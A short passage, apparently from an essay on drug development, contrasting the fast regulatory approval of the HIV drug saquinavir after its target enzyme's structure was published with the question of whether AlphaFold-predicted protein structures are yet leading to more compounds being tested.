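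Institutions can also speed up a field. Laboratories published the structure of a key HIV enzyme in 1989, and US regulators approved the first drug to block it, saquinavir, in 1995. Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years. Knowing the enzyme's structure helped chemists design the drug, but regulators had also created faster routes to approval, a political decision prompted by the AIDS epidemic.

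AlphaFold can be used to test whether bottlenecks are resolved one after another. If a lack of basic research now holds back drugs for proteins with newly predicted structures, researchers should test more compounds against these proteins as that research accumulates. Hill and Stein's data, which run to 2024, don't yet show an increase.
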